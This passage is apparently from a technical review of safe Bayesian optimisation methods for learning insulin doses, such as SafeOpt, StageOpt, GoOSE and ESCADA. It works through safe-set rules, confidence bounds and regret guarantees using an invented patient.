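In the earlier example, a single reading at 4.81 units gave a prediction of 94 mg/dL with a standard deviation of about 10. The interval now runs from 38 to 150 mg/dL, so the dose still does not qualify as safe, even though the patient has just taken it and ended the meal at 92.5 mg/dL.

Reducing the failure probability δ a hundredfold, to 0.01 per cent, raises β only from 5.7 to 6.8, because β depends on the logarithm of δ. Doubling $B$ instead raises β to 7.7. The assumption about the patient's response therefore affects the margin more than the confidence level does, which is a problem because $B$ is also the hardest input to justify. Fiedler and colleagues say that a limit on the RKHS norm is very difficult to derive from reasonable prior knowledge.

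β also grows during the run. If the doses may lie anywhere between 0 and 10 units, $\gamma$ passes 20 within 63 meals, and β is then above 9. A model that also covers meal sizes and starting glucose values has more to learn, and its $\gamma$ is larger still. Meanwhile the standard deviations shrink at the doses that the patient takes, so the intervals there can still narrow.

Part of this growth is avoidable. $\gamma$ is calculated as if every reading were as informative as possible, but readings from similar doses give much less information. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the safety result still holds if $\gamma$ is replaced by the information gained from the actual readings. Fiedler and colleagues compute a multiplier of the same type directly from the kernel matrix of the doses tried. They report that the resulting intervals are often not much wider than those from common rules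 of thumb.

Even so, the proof requires a lot of data in the example. With the information actually gained from repeated trials of 4 units, β is about 6.2, and the patient needs around 40 readings at that dose before the interval shrinks to 135–155, compared with four readings when β = 2. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a fixed β of 2 on their drones, but no proof of this kind covers a whole run with that value. The examples below keep β = 2 only because the arithmetic is simpler.

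The original SafeOpt paper used a far larger multiplier, the square root of $2B + 300\,\gamma_n \ln^3(n/\delta)$, where $B$ is an upper bound on the squared norm. This multiplier is valid only if the noise never exceeds a fixed size. For the invented patient in the second round, it gives a margin of about 355 standard deviations, or more than 3,400 mg/dL, on each side of the prediction. Chowdhury and Gopalan's result made the margins much smaller and also allowed normally distributed noise, which has no fixed maximum.

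### SafeOpt's rule for untested doses

Sui and colleagues developed SafeOpt with medical treatment as one of the intended uses. One of their tests used records of spinal cord stimulation in injured rats, where bad electrode settings are often painful. The algorithm starts from a seed and extends the safe set to neighbouring options with a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how fast the outcome can change. For a single lower threshold $h$, the rule is

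$$S_n = \bigcup_{d \in S_{n-1}} \{\, d' : \ell_n(d) - L\,|d - d'| \ge h \,\}$$

A dose $d'$ joins the set if the lower bound at some dose $d$ already in the set, minus the largest drop that could occur between $d$ and $d'$, is still above the threshold. This test does not use the confidence interval at $d'$ itself, so a dose can qualify even if the model has almost no information about it.

For insulin, the slope is the correction factor, which clinicians already estimate. A slope limit of 50 mg/dL per unit means the patient's factor does not exceed 50 at any dose. The invented patient's factor is 40, so a limit of 50 leaves some room for error.

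After the four meals at 4 units, the confidence interval for glucose at that dose is 135 to 155 mg/dL. With a slope limit of 50 mg/dL per unit, glucose cannot drop below 70 unless the dose is more than (135 − 70)/50 = 1.3 units away. It cannot rise above 180 unless the dose is more than (180 − 155)/50 = 0.5 units away. A dose must pass both tests, so the certified safe set is only 3.5 to 4.5 units.

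This is more cautious than it needs to be. A Lipschitz constant limits changes in both directions, so the rule guards against the possibility that extra insulin might raise glucose. The proof by Townsend, Seron and Goodwin, that more insulin means lower glucose in a standard small model, suggests adding the direction as a further assumption. The upper limit then restricts only smaller doses and the lower limit only larger ones:

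$$155 + 50\,(4 - d) \le 180 \ \text{ for } d < 4, \qquad 135 - 50\,(d - 4) \ge 70 \ \text{ for } d > 4$$

These conditions certify doses from 3.5 to 5.3 units. The true safe range on the patient's line is 3.1 to 5.9 units. The certified set includes the best dose, 4.81 units, although the patient has never taken more than 4. A trial near the edge of the set could extend it further in the next round.

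### Confidence bounds without a slope limit

Sui and colleagues had already suggested certifying a dose by checking its own lower confidence bound. Their modified rule accepts a dose that passes either this test or the slope test, and they note that in practice one can drop the slope test by setting $L = \infty$. Berkenkamp and colleagues used the rule without the slope test in their experiments and proved that it is safe. Their safe set consists of the seed and every dose whose own bounds satisfy all the constraints, which is the set $S_n$ from the start of this section with the seed added. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle also use such a bound, but build it into the cost function as a barrier.

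The table applies both approaches to the invented patient after the four meals at 4 units.

| Dose (units) | Glucose on the patient's line | Interval from the model, β = 2 | Range from the slope limit and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 185 | 121–249 | 135–205 |
| 3.5 | 165 | 126–204 | 135–180 |
| 4.0 | 145 | 135–155 | 135–155 |
| 4.5 | 125 | 86–164 | 110–155 |
| 5.0 | 105 | 41–169 | 85–155 |
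| 5.3 | 93 | 21–165 | 70–155 |
| 5.5 | 85 | 9–161 | 60–155 |

Confidence bounds alone certify doses from about 3.7 to 4.7 units. The slope limit and the direction certify a range nearly twice as wide because they rule out curves that the kernel permits. Under this kernel, a slope of −120 mg/dL per unit is only two standard deviations from the calculator's −40. But once the patient has tried several doses, the model's intervals between them become narrow, and the confidence bounds can certify a dose that the slope test would reject.

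Berkenkamp and colleagues left out the slope limit because a suitable constant is hard to specify. A value that is too high makes the algorithm needlessly cautious, and one that is too low can let it try unsafe settings. They also argue that the kernel already describes how smooth the function is, in terms that are easier to set. Without the limit, however, they could no longer easily prove that the algorithm eventually explores everything it could safely reach.

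*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) avoids this loss by replacing the Lipschitz constant with the limit on the RKHS norm, which also limits the slope. With $B = 2$ and the example's kernel, the slope of the patient's response can differ from that of the calculator's line by at most 80 mg/dL per unit, so glucose can fall by at most 120 mg/dL per unit. If we still assume the direction of the effect, this slope limit and the interval at 4 units certify only doses from 3.8 to 4.5 units.

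Contrary to Berkenkamp and colleagues, Fiedler and colleagues argue that a slope limit is extra knowledge with a clear practical meaning and that an algorithm should use it. This is debatable in robotics, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* remarks that finding such a limit is not trivial. Their case is stronger for insulin, because clinics routinely estimate correction factors but nobody measures a patient's RKHS norm. However, a correction factor from a rule of thumb is only an average, and the slope limit has to cover the steepest part of the patient's response.

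### Why every dose in the set is safe

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove safety by induction over rounds. They assume that the confidence bounds contain the true response at all doses in all rounds, which happens with probability at least $1-\delta$.

In round zero the safe set is the seed, which is safe by assumption. Now suppose that every dose in $S_{n-1}$ is safe, and take any dose $d'$ in $S_n$. By the rule, $S_{n-1}$ contains some dose $d$ with $\ell_n(d) - L|d-d'| \ge 70$. Therefore

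$$f(d') \ \ge\ f(d) - L\,|d-d'| \ \ge\ \ell_n(d) - L\,|d-d'| \ \ge\ 70$$

The first inequality follows from the slope limit and the second from the validity of the bounds. The same argument with the upper bound shows that $f(d') \le 180$. Every dose in $S_n$ is therefore safe, and by induction so is every dose in the later sets. The algorithm gives only doses from these sets, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ it never gives an unsafe one.

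If the algorithm uses confidence bounds alone, the proof is even shorter. A dose outside the seed is in the set only if $\ell_n(d) \ge 70$, and if the bounds are valid, $f(d) \ge \ell_n(d)$. Neither proof depends on how the algorithm picks a dose from the set, so designers can change the acquisition rule without changing the safety proof. However, the safety guarantee doesn't cover a patient who takes more than the recommended dose.

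The proof is simple because its premises are strong. The next table shows what could happen to the invented patient if one premise failed while the others held. Every row except the first gives the worst possible outcome at 5.3 units, the largest certified dose.

| Premise | Example of a failure | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The seed is safe | 4 units really leaves glucose at 65 | Hypoglycaemia at the first trial |
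| The bounds are valid | Glucose at 4 units is really 125, outside the interval of 135–155 | 60 mg/dL |
| The slope limit is correct | One unit lowers glucose by 68, as the 1700 rule gives for someone on 25 units a day | 47 mg/dL |
| The response does not change | Exercise lowers glucose by 20 after every dose | 50 mg/dL |
| The noise is as assumed | The sensor reads 15 too high on average | 55 mg/dL |
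| More insulin never raises glucose (needed only for the wider range) | Glucose rises with the dose as fast as the slope limit allows | 220 mg/dL |

Some of these premises overlap, because the bounds are valid only if the noise averages zero and behaves as $R$ describes, and the kernel and $B$ suit the patient. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, tune electric motors with a safe set of the same kind. They state that their safety guarantee relies on the bounds holding, which in practice depends on the choice of kernel, its calibration and the assumptions about norm and noise.

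The assumption that a patient's response stays the same is hard to accept in medicine. Sui and colleagues (2018) chose spinal stimulation patterns for a tetraplegic patient over ten weeks and 564 trials. They acknowledge that their method assumes the patient's condition and response do not improve over that time, although the therapy aimed to restore movement. They report no unsafe stimulation, which is encouraging, but one patient cannot show how often the assumption matters.

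The seed is also a bigger assumption in insulin dosing than it looks, because it has to be safe for the current meal. Four units is a good seed for the invented patient's 40 g meal, but with a 10 g snack from the same starting glucose, it would leave the patient at 25 mg/dL. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore assume that every context has at least one dose already known to be safe. In their approach, either someone supplies a safe starting dose for every context in advance, or the algorithm stops for expert input whenever its safe set is empty.

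## How a safe set grows and where it stops

After the four meals at 4 units, confidence bounds alone certified doses from about 3.7 to 4.7 units as safe for the invented patient. More meals at 4 units would hardly widen this range, because the model treats other doses as related to 4 units but different from it. Even after a thousand readings at 4 units, the standard deviation at 5 units would still be 32 mg/dL. The safe set grows only if the algorithm tries other doses inside it, particularly those near its edge.

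### Expanders and maximisers

An *expander* is a dose in the safe set at which a favourable result would certify at least one dose outside it. For the lower glucose limit, a dose $d$ is an expander if some dose $d'$ outside the set satisfies

$$u_n(d) - L\,|d - d'| \ge 70$$

This is SafeOpt's slope test with the upper confidence bound in place of the lower one, so it uses the highest glucose in the model's confidence interval at $d$.

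A *maximiser* is a dose in the safe set that could still turn out to be the best. Berkenkamp and colleagues count a dose as a maximiser if its best possible result is at least as good as the best result that any dose in the set guarantees. Here, the best result is the one closest to the glucose target of 112.5 mg/dL. Suppose that, after meals at 4.8 units, the estimated glucose range for that dose has narrowed to 103–123 mg/dL, which is at most 10.5 from the target. If the range for 4 units is 135–155 mg/dL, at least 22.5 from the target, then 4 units is no longer a maximiser.

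SafeOpt tries the expander or maximiser with the widest confidence interval. For the invented patient, if the algorithm uses the slope limit and the direction of the effect, that dose is 5.3 units, where glucose could be from 70 to 155. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that this rule makes the algorithm explore almost exclusively at first, because the widest intervals usually lie at the boundary of the set. In one series of 30 drone flights, their algorithm first tested settings close to the initial ones, then widely spaced settings to enlarge the set, and finally a fine grid around the best settings.

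### The reachable set

Suppose the patient's true glucose at dose $d$ is $145 - 40(d-4)$, and the slope limit is 50 mg/dL per unit as before. The algorithm repeats each dose until the dose's interval has narrowed to 10 mg/dL on either side of the true value. With β = 2, this takes about four meals per dose. The algorithm then moves to the largest dose it has certified.

| Dose tried (units) | True glucose | Interval | Largest dose certified |
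|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 145 | 135–155 | 5.30 |
| 5.30 | 93 | 83–103 | 5.56 |
| 5.56 | 82.6 | 72.6–92.6 | 5.61 |
| 5.61 | 80.5 | 70.5–90.5 | 5.62 |

Growth stops at 5.625 units, where true glucose is 80 mg/dL and the lower bound is exactly 70. Doses up to 5.875 units are safe, but the set cannot include the last quarter of a unit while the margin is 10 mg/dL. The steps shrink because the slope limit is steeper than the patient's true slope. Each step covers 40/50, or 80 per cent, of the remaining distance, and would cover half if the slope limit were 80 instead of 50. At the other end, the set grows from 3.5 units down to 3.375, although doses down to 3.125 are safe.

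Greater precision extends the set, but slowly. Reducing the margin to 5 mg/dL would raise the upper end to 5.75 units but take about 16 meals at each dose instead of four.

Berkenkamp and colleagues and Sui and colleagues describe this stopping point with a one-step operator. For the lower limit it is

$$R_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \{\, d' : f(d) - \epsilon - L\,|d-d'| \ge 70 \ \text{ for some } d \in S \,\}$$

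where $\epsilon$ is the precision to which the algorithm learns the response. Applying the operator to the seed $S_0$ again and again, until nothing more joins, gives the *reachable set* $\bar{R}_\epsilon(S_0)$. For the invented patient, with both limits and the known direction, it runs from 3.375 to 5.625 units. Nobody can compute it in advance for a real patient, since it depends on the true response $f$. It serves as a benchmark, because an algorithm that relies on the same slope limit, seed and precision cannot count on certifying more.

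SafeOpt's optimality guarantee is relative to this benchmark. After enough trials, the dose it reports is within $\epsilon$ of the best dose in the reachable set, which may be worse than the best safe dose overall. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that $n^*$ trials are enough, where $n^*$ is the smallest number for which

$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}\,\gamma_{n^*}} \ge \frac{C\,(|\bar{R}_0(S_0)| + 1)}{\epsilon^2}$$

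In this formula, β is the square of the multiplier used so far, $C$ depends on the noise, and $|\bar{R}_0(S_0)|$ is the number of doses the search could reach with perfect precision. For the invented patient, with doses 0.1 units apart and a precision of 10 mg/dL, the formula gives more than a million meals, or over a thousand years at three a day. The growth in the table took only about sixteen meals, so although the theorem proves that the search finishes, it isn't useful for predicting when.

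The figure is so large partly because the bound grows with the number of doses on the grid. Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, point out that once an algorithm has an accurate estimate of the response at one dose, it can certify the doses around it, however fine the grid. They add that a fairly trivial method would have a better guarantee. It would repeat every certified dose until its outcome is known accurately enough, use the slope limit to certify more doses, and start again.

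### When expansion is worth its risk

For a 40 g meal, none of this growth helps the patient, because the dose that reaches the target, 4.81 units, is inside the certified range of 3.5 to 5.3 from the start. The trials at 5.3, 5.56 and 5.61 units leave glucose at 93, 83 and 81 mg/dL, and four meals at each dose add about 326 mg/dL to the regret. If the patient's glucose itself varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, about one in seven meals at 5.61 units also ends below 70 mg/dL, compared with practically none at 4.81.

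Expanding the safe set helps when the target dose lies outside it. SafeOpt's original slope rule, which ignores the direction of the effect, certified only 3.5 to 4.5 units. Dosing 4.5 units at meals would then extend the set to 5.4 units, which would include the target of 4.81. The algorithm can't determine in advance whether the target dose is inside the set, and SafeOpt chooses expanders without checking whether doses beyond the edge could be better than those inside.

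StageOpt, which Sui and colleagues tested on spinal stimulation, goes further in the same direction by devoting its whole first stage to expanders. It starts looking for the best option only when every expander's interval is narrower than $\epsilon$ or a fixed number of trials runs out. In simulations of 100 trials, the first stage ended once the safe set had not grown for ten trials, or after 80 trials at the latest. StageOpt enlarged the set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good options sooner.

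The paper recommends separate stages especially when safety and benefit are on different scales or need different measurements. This is less relevant to insulin, because the same glucose trace measures both safety and benefit. The paper's clinical experiment also indicates roughly how long a patient may have to wait. The physicians were confident after 300 to 400 trials that the algorithm had found the whole safe region, and its choices clearly beat the physicians' best one only after about 400 of the 564 trials. If the trials were evenly spread over the ten weeks, the 400th came in about the seventh week.

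*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), an add-on to any ordinary optimiser that expands the safe set only when the optimiser proposes a dose outside it. GoOSE keeps a pessimistic safe set of doses it has certified and an optimistic set of doses it may still be able to certify if the response is as favourable as the intervals allow. The optimiser proposes a dose from the optimistic set. If GoOSE has already certified that dose, the trial goes ahead. Otherwise, GoOSE tries certified doses that are informative about the proposed dose until it can either certify that dose or rule it out and ask the optimiser for another.

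For the invented patient, an optimiser aiming at 112.5 mg/dL would propose about 4.8 units, and GoOSE would allow that dose without expanding the safe set. It would allow 5.6 units only after four meals at 5.3 units and four at 5.56.

In tests on randomly generated functions, GoOSE's average regret fell faster than SafeOpt's or StageOpt's. The difference was larger in two dimensions, where a safe set has more boundary to explore. Turchetta and colleagues used the same function for performance and safety in these tests, so the best options were the ones furthest above the safety limit, and trials at the boundary were especially wasteful. Insulin dosing is similar when the glucose target is well inside the safe range. If the best dose were close to a limit, GoOSE would save fewer trials, and its worst-case bound is no better than the bound for full exploration.

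Demirel and colleagues object that this procedure does not fit medical treatment. GoOSE tests other doses before it gives the one the optimiser proposed, and a patient who is about to eat can't take several trial doses first, so the procedure can't be used within a single meal. A designer could give the best certified dose now and leave the tests to later meals, but those meals will differ in size and starting glucose, and each test dose will still be the only insulin the patient gets for that meal. SafeOpt and StageOpt have a milder version of this problem, because they never require an extra dose but do replace a good dose with a more informative one. Demirel and colleagues limit this by giving a purely exploratory dose only if no certified dose could still reach the target.

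There is also the question of which certified dose to use for a test. The methods above mostly pick the one with the widest interval, which is only a rough guide to what a trial would reveal about doses outside the set. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measure this directly. If $p$ is the model's probability that some dose is unsafe, the uncertainty about its safety is the entropy

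$$H = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is 0.69 when $p$ is one half and close to zero when the model is nearly sure either way. Their algorithm looks for the certified dose whose reading would, on average, reduce this entropy most for some other dose. It compares the reduction with the information a reading would give about the best achievable outcome, and picks the dose with the larger gain.

After the four meals at 4 units, the model puts the chance that 5.5 units would take the invented patient below 70 at 35 per cent, an entropy of 0.65. Under Bottero and colleagues' approximation, one reading at 4.6 units would reduce this entropy to 0.48 on average, while a fifth reading at 4 units would barely change it. The method needs no slope limit, but it may still use meals to find out whether 5.5 units is safe when the patient does not need that dose.

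They also show why an optimiser confined to the safe set may miss the true optimum. In their example, the best point inside the set lies near its left boundary and the true optimum lies beyond the right one, so the optimiser keeps testing on the left and never finds the optimum. This particular problem does not arise when the goal is a target glucose level and glucose falls steadily with dose. If no certified dose reaches the target, the one that comes closest is at the edge of the set nearest the optimal dose, so the optimiser is already testing on the correct side.

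### The choice of seed

When only low glucose counts, zero insulin is the obvious seed. It leaves the invented patient at 305 mg/dL, far above the lower limit. Once the interval there has narrowed to 295–315, a slope limit of 50 mg/dL per unit would allow a first jump to 4.5 units. The safety of such a large jump depends heavily on the slope limit being correct. If a unit actually lowers this patient's glucose by 60 mg/dL, 4.5 units leaves it at 35. Over a step of half a unit, the same error lowers glucose by only 5 mg/dL more than the slope limit predicts.

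An upper limit rules out zero insulin as a seed, and even a safe seed may be too close to a limit to be useful. At 3.2 units, the patient's glucose is 177 mg/dL, so a margin of 10 puts the upper bound at 187. Under the symmetric slope rule, this certifies no other dose. Growth can't begin until the margin falls below 3 mg/dL, which takes about 45 meals, and the patient's glucose stays at 177 during that time. If the algorithm assumes that more insulin never raises glucose, larger doses have to be checked only against the lower limit, and the same interval certifies doses up to 5.1 units.

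Demirel and colleagues took their seeds from two bolus calculators, one with ordinary settings and one tuned to each simulated patient. Doses from the ordinary calculator caused hypoglycaemia 6.1 per cent of the time. When the algorithm started from these doses and gave 15 doses for each meal, 0.31 per cent of them caused hypoglycaemia, compared with 0.07 per cent when it started from the tuned calculator. The algorithm can recover from a bad seed, but the patient still receives that seed as the first dose. The results are consistent with most of the lows coming from these first doses, since a fifteenth of 6.1 per cent is about 0.4 per cent.

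A seed can also be in the wrong place. Sui and colleagues warn that an algorithm may never find the best option if unsafe options separate it from the seed. A slope rule cannot certify a safe dose beyond the unsafe ones, because any lower bound high enough to do so would also certify the unsafe doses in between. More data from the near side may not help. Losalka and Scarlett give the example of a function that is flat throughout the seed region, under a kernel that permits isolated bumps elsewhere. No number of readings from the flat region can distinguish safe bumps from unsafe ones.

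Data from another system can add a separate safe region. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tune mobile-phone antennas and start the search on each one with ten data points from the most similar antenna. In one example, these points created three separate safe regions before the search began.

A version for insulin would borrow data from similar patients, so the choice of those patients would affect safety. Castell Blasco and Bouton measure similarity by correlation, which ignores differences in level. If a patient's glucose is always 50 mg/dL lower than the invented patient's, their responses are perfectly correlated, but 5 units would leave the invented patient at 105 mg/dL and the other at 55 mg/dL.

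### What a monotone response adds

If more insulin always means lower glucose, the safe doses for a given meal form one unbroken range. Losalka and Scarlett prove results for this kind of response, with drug toxicity as their main example. They assume that toxicity rises continuously with the dose and that a dose of zero is safe. Their algorithm, M-SafeUCB, can then reach every safe dose without tracking expanders. For each type of patient, it finds the highest dose at which the upper confidence bound on toxicity equals the limit. It tries the most uncertain of these doses next.

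In a simulated trial, toxicity depended on dose $d$ and rescaled age $a$ as $1/(1+e^{-5da})$, with a limit of 0.9. M-SafeUCB found the boundary of the safe set almost exactly without giving an unsafe dose. SafeOpt also avoided unsafe doses and found the boundary about as well, but its regret was worse when its slope limit was set too low, and it could take more than ten times as much computation. The simulated readings had no noise, which makes the task much easier than learning from glucose readings.

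M-SafeUCB looks for the highest dose the patient can tolerate. That makes sense for some cancer drugs, but it is the wrong goal for insulin because it would take the invented patient's glucose down towards 70 mg/dL. In *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, Losalka and Scarlett (2024) instead separate the objective from the safety function and require only the safety function to be monotone. They call expansion "purely explorative" and warn that it can take many poor trials. Their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, therefore expands only where a better outcome is still possible.

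Deciding where that is requires knowing how fast the objective can improve with dose and the least by which safety must change. To apply the same idea to insulin, suppose every unit lowers the invented patient's glucose by at least 20 mg/dL. Meals at 4.8 units have put glucose between 103 and 123 mg/dL, so any dose above about 5.3 units must leave it below the target, and there is no reason to certify larger doses for this meal.

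Both papers depend on zero being a safe dose, which it is not if glucose also has an upper limit.

### From one meal to another

A person rarely eats exactly 40 g of carbohydrate from the same starting glucose four times, so it helps to share data between contexts. Berkenkamp and colleagues did this by multiplying two kernels, one for the similarity of the settings and one for the similarity of the contexts. In their example, six trials in one context gave the model a safe set in an untried context.

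For the invented patient, let similarity between meals of $c$ and $c'$ grams fall off as $\exp(-(c-c')^2/800)$. With β = 2, the four 40 g meals at 4 units then certify doses from 3.6 to 4.4 units for a 35 g meal the patient has never eaten, a range that includes the ideal dose of 4.31 units. They certify no dose for a 45 g meal. The interval for that meal is 143 to 187 at 4 units, and at larger doses it widens faster than it falls. If only the lower limit applied, the same data would certify every dose up to about 4.9 units for that meal, so the upper limit prevents the transfer.

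Demirel and colleagues compared learning one meal at a time with learning 30 different meals in rotation, again with 15 doses for each. With rotation, hypoglycaemia fell from 0.31 to 0.05 per cent of doses and hyperglycaemia from 1.5 to 0.6 per cent. The model also had up to 450 readings per patient instead of 15, about five months of meals. Hypoglycaemia fell without the safety rule too, from 1.75 to 0.10 per cent, which suggests that much of the improvement probably came from better predictions rather than the larger safe sets.

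The theory does not account for this. In the bound that Berkenkamp and colleagues prove, a trial counts only towards the context in which it took place, and readings in other contexts increase the multiplier. They acknowledge that this makes the bound conservative.

### Doses that stay in the set after an error

Many of these algorithms add doses to the safe set but never remove them. Suppose several readings at 5.3 units are too high, and the algorithm estimates that glucose at that dose is between 105 and 125 when it is really 93. With the slope limit of 50, it then certifies doses up to 6.0 units as safe, although 6.0 units would lower the patient's glucose to 65.

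The bounds in the original SafeOpt and StageOpt never loosen, so 6.0 units stays in the safe set permanently. Demirel and colleagues recompute their intervals, as do Bottero and colleagues, but both groups unite each new safe set with the previous one, so the dose stays in their sets too. Later readings at 5.3 units might give an interval of 83 to 103, which does not overlap the old one. Two valid intervals for the same dose must overlap, so at least one of the assumptions behind them has failed. A designer could use this contradiction to trigger an alarm.

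How much harm the 6.0-unit dose does depends on the acquisition rule. An algorithm that picks the dose with the predicted outcome closest to 112.5 would soon stop choosing 6.0 units, even though that dose remains in the safe set. SafeOpt could choose it again as an expander. A set that never shrinks also keeps doses that were safe when they were added but are now too strong because the patient's insulin sensitivity has increased.

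The practical version of SafeOpt can drop such doses because it recomputes the safe set in every round. Losalka and Scarlett's M-SafeOpt can also drop them. Both methods exempt the starting doses from the safety test, so an unsafe starting dose stays in the set however many low readings it produces. Sui and colleagues describe a practical variant of StageOpt that tests the starting doses too. If no dose passes, the algorithm has none to recommend.

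## Learning doses with limits on both sides: ESCADA

SafeOpt looks for the highest outcome it can reach safely. In insulin dosing, the best dose brings glucose to a target, and glucose can end up above or below it. Demirel and colleagues call this task *leveling*. Their other examples are blood sodium, which should stay between 135 and 145 milliequivalents per litre, and blood pressure. Their algorithm, ESCADA (Efficient Safety and Context Aware Dose Allocation), combines a safe set that has lower and upper limits with an acquisition rule designed for a target.

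### Why a reward is a poor substitute for a target

GP-UCB, the standard optimistic algorithm, picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound on its reward. To use it for insulin, a designer has to convert the distance from the target into a reward. Demirel and colleagues tested three ways of doing this, where $y$ is the glucose reading and $T$ the target:

$$r_1 = -\ln(|y-T|+1), \qquad r_2 = 1-\exp(|y-T|/20), \qquad r_3 = -|y-T|$$

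| Glucose (mg/dL), target 112.5 | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 122.5 | −2.4 | −0.6 | −10 |
| 152.5 | −3.7 | −6.4 | −40 |
| 212.5 | −4.6 | −147 | −100 |

All three rewards are highest at the target, but they give the model very different functions to learn. The logarithmic reward falls more over the first 10 mg/dL from the target than over the next 90, and 10 mg/dL corresponds to a quarter of a unit of insulin for the invented patient. This makes the reward a narrow spike, which a Gaussian process set up to predict similar results for doses a unit apart will smooth away. The exponential reward is fairly flat near the target and then falls so steeply that one bad reading can dominate the model. Even if glucose is a smooth function of dose that a Gaussian process learns easily, a reward computed from it may be harder to learn.

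These rewards also discard the sign of the error. Readings of 92.5 and 132.5 are both 20 away from the target, although the dose should be lower in the first case and higher in the second. For the same reason, the reward doesn't show whether glucose is within the limits, unless the target is halfway between them. A distance of 50 from a target of 112.5 could mean a glucose of 162.5, which is in range, or 62.5, which is hypoglycaemia. To apply a safety rule, the designer would need a second Gaussian process for glucose itself.

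In the simulations, GP-UCB with the logarithmic reward left glucose outside the 70–180 range after 44 per cent of doses. The figure was 37 per cent with the exponential reward, 9 per cent with the plain distance, and 20 per cent for an ordinary bolus calculator, which does not learn. For TACO, ESCADA's acquisition rule, it was 0.7 per cent, even without a safety rule. Unlike GP-UCB, TACO models glucose instead of a reward, and it also picks doses differently. The experiment does not show how much each difference contributed.

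The same group had previously used a form of GP-UCB for insulin dosing. In *Optimizing Dynamic Treatment Regimes via Volatile Contextual Gaussian Process Bandits*, Celik and Tekin let the set of admissible doses change from one meal to the next, and reported that their algorithm compared favourably with traditional methods in simulation. A master's thesis on the same approach, *Diabetes management VIA gaussian process bandits* (2021), adds a pilot study of interfaces that let a few clinicians and patients interact with the model.

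### Expansion with two limits

ESCADA keeps a separate safe set $S_n(z)$ for every context $z$, meaning every combination of meal size and starting glucose. A dose $d'$ joins the set if some dose $d$ already in it passes both of these tests:

$$\ell_n(z,d) - L\,|d-d'| \ge 70 \qquad \text{and} \qquad u_n(z,d) + L\,|d-d'| \le 180$$

This is SafeOpt's slope test applied to both limits. The same dose $d$ has to pass both tests, so the set can extend only as far as the nearer limit allows. For the invented patient after four meals at 4 units, the upper limit is nearer, and with a slope limit of 50 mg/dL per unit the set extends only half a unit in each direction. The set expands fastest from doses that leave glucose near 125 mg/dL, the middle of the range.

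In the proofs, Demirel and colleagues measure the distance between doses with the kernel and set $L$ equal to the upper limit on the RKHS norm, so the designer has to justify one constant instead of two. For insulin, they suggest measuring distance as the difference in units, as in the tests above, and setting $L$ much larger than the patient's correction factor.

A large $L$ is safer but slows the expansion. Suppose $L$ is 200, five times the invented patient's true factor of 40, and the algorithm narrows each interval to 10 mg/dL on either side before moving on. The set needs five expansions to grow from 4 units to the target dose of 4.81, compared with two when $L = 50$.

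### TACO, the acquisition rule

Optimism alone is not enough to choose a dose when the goal is a target. An optimist assumes the best outcome that each interval allows, and for every dose whose interval contains 112.5, the best outcome is a perfect result. Many doses can tie in this way. TACO (target-based confident acquisition) breaks the tie with the prediction:

1. Find the safe doses whose confidence intervals contain the target.
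2. If there are any, give the one whose predicted glucose is closest to the target.
3. If there are none, give the safe dose with the widest interval.

The first step removes doses that almost certainly miss the target. In the second step, TACO can still choose an uncertain dose, because the dose's wide interval keeps it among the candidates. TACO explores for its own sake only in the third step.

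After the four meals at 4 units, with $L = 50$ and a confidence multiplier of 2, the invented patient's safe set runs from 3.5 to 4.5 units. The interval at 4 units, 135–155 mg/dL, excludes the target. Only doses above about 4.25 units have intervals that include it. Of these, 4.5 units has the closest prediction, 125 mg/dL, so TACO gives that dose at the fifth meal. If the reading is 125, the interval at 4.5 units shrinks to 107–143 and the safe set extends to 5.2 units. At the sixth meal TACO gives 4.81 units, the ideal dose, without first testing 5.2 units as SafeOpt might.

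The third step can work less well with $L = 200$. The same four meals are then enough to certify only doses from 3.875 to 4.125 units, and no interval in that range includes 112.5. The intervals at the two ends of the set are equally wide, so TACO may give the smaller dose even though every prediction indicates that the patient needs more insulin. A designer who trusts that insulin lowers glucose could restrict this step to the end of the set nearer the target.

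### The three theorems

The first theorem is about safety. If a safe seed $S_0(z)$ is available for every context $z$, then

$$P\big(70 \le f(z_n,d_n) \le 180 \ \text{ for all } n\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The proof is the same induction as for SafeOpt, with two limits instead of one. The theorem's condition is hard to meet. Because the seeds come from the bolus calculator, the theorem assumes that the patient already has a calculator whose settings keep glucose in range at every meal. ESCADA then only has to learn how to bring glucose closer to the target.

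The second theorem limits the regret of TACO without a safety rule, for any fixed sequence of contexts. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_N \le \sqrt{C\,N\,\beta_N\,\gamma_N}, \qquad C = \frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})}$$

Here $\gamma_N$ is the most information that $N$ readings could give about the patient's response to that sequence of meals. The β in this formula is the square of the confidence multiplier.

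Without a safety rule, the ideal dose is always available and its interval contains the target, so TACO never reaches its third step. The interval for the dose TACO gives contains both the target and the true glucose, so the error cannot exceed the interval's width, $2\sqrt{\beta_n}\,\sigma_{n-1}$. Adding up these widths over all rounds gives the bound. For smooth kernels, this bound grows more slowly than $N$, so the average error per meal eventually falls towards zero.

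With a safety rule, the ideal dose may lie outside the safe set at first, so the third theorem needs a *safe path*. This is a stretch of doses from some dose in the seed to the ideal dose, along which glucose stays more than a margin $\epsilon$ inside both limits. If such a path exists, and the distance between doses grows with the difference in units, then

$$R_N \le \sqrt{C\,N\,\beta_N\,\gamma_N} + \overline{T}N_z$$

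with probability at least $1-\delta$. $\overline{T}$ is the highest possible glucose value and $N_z$ is a number of rounds that does not depend on $N$. In other words, safety adds a fixed amount to the regret, however long the run.

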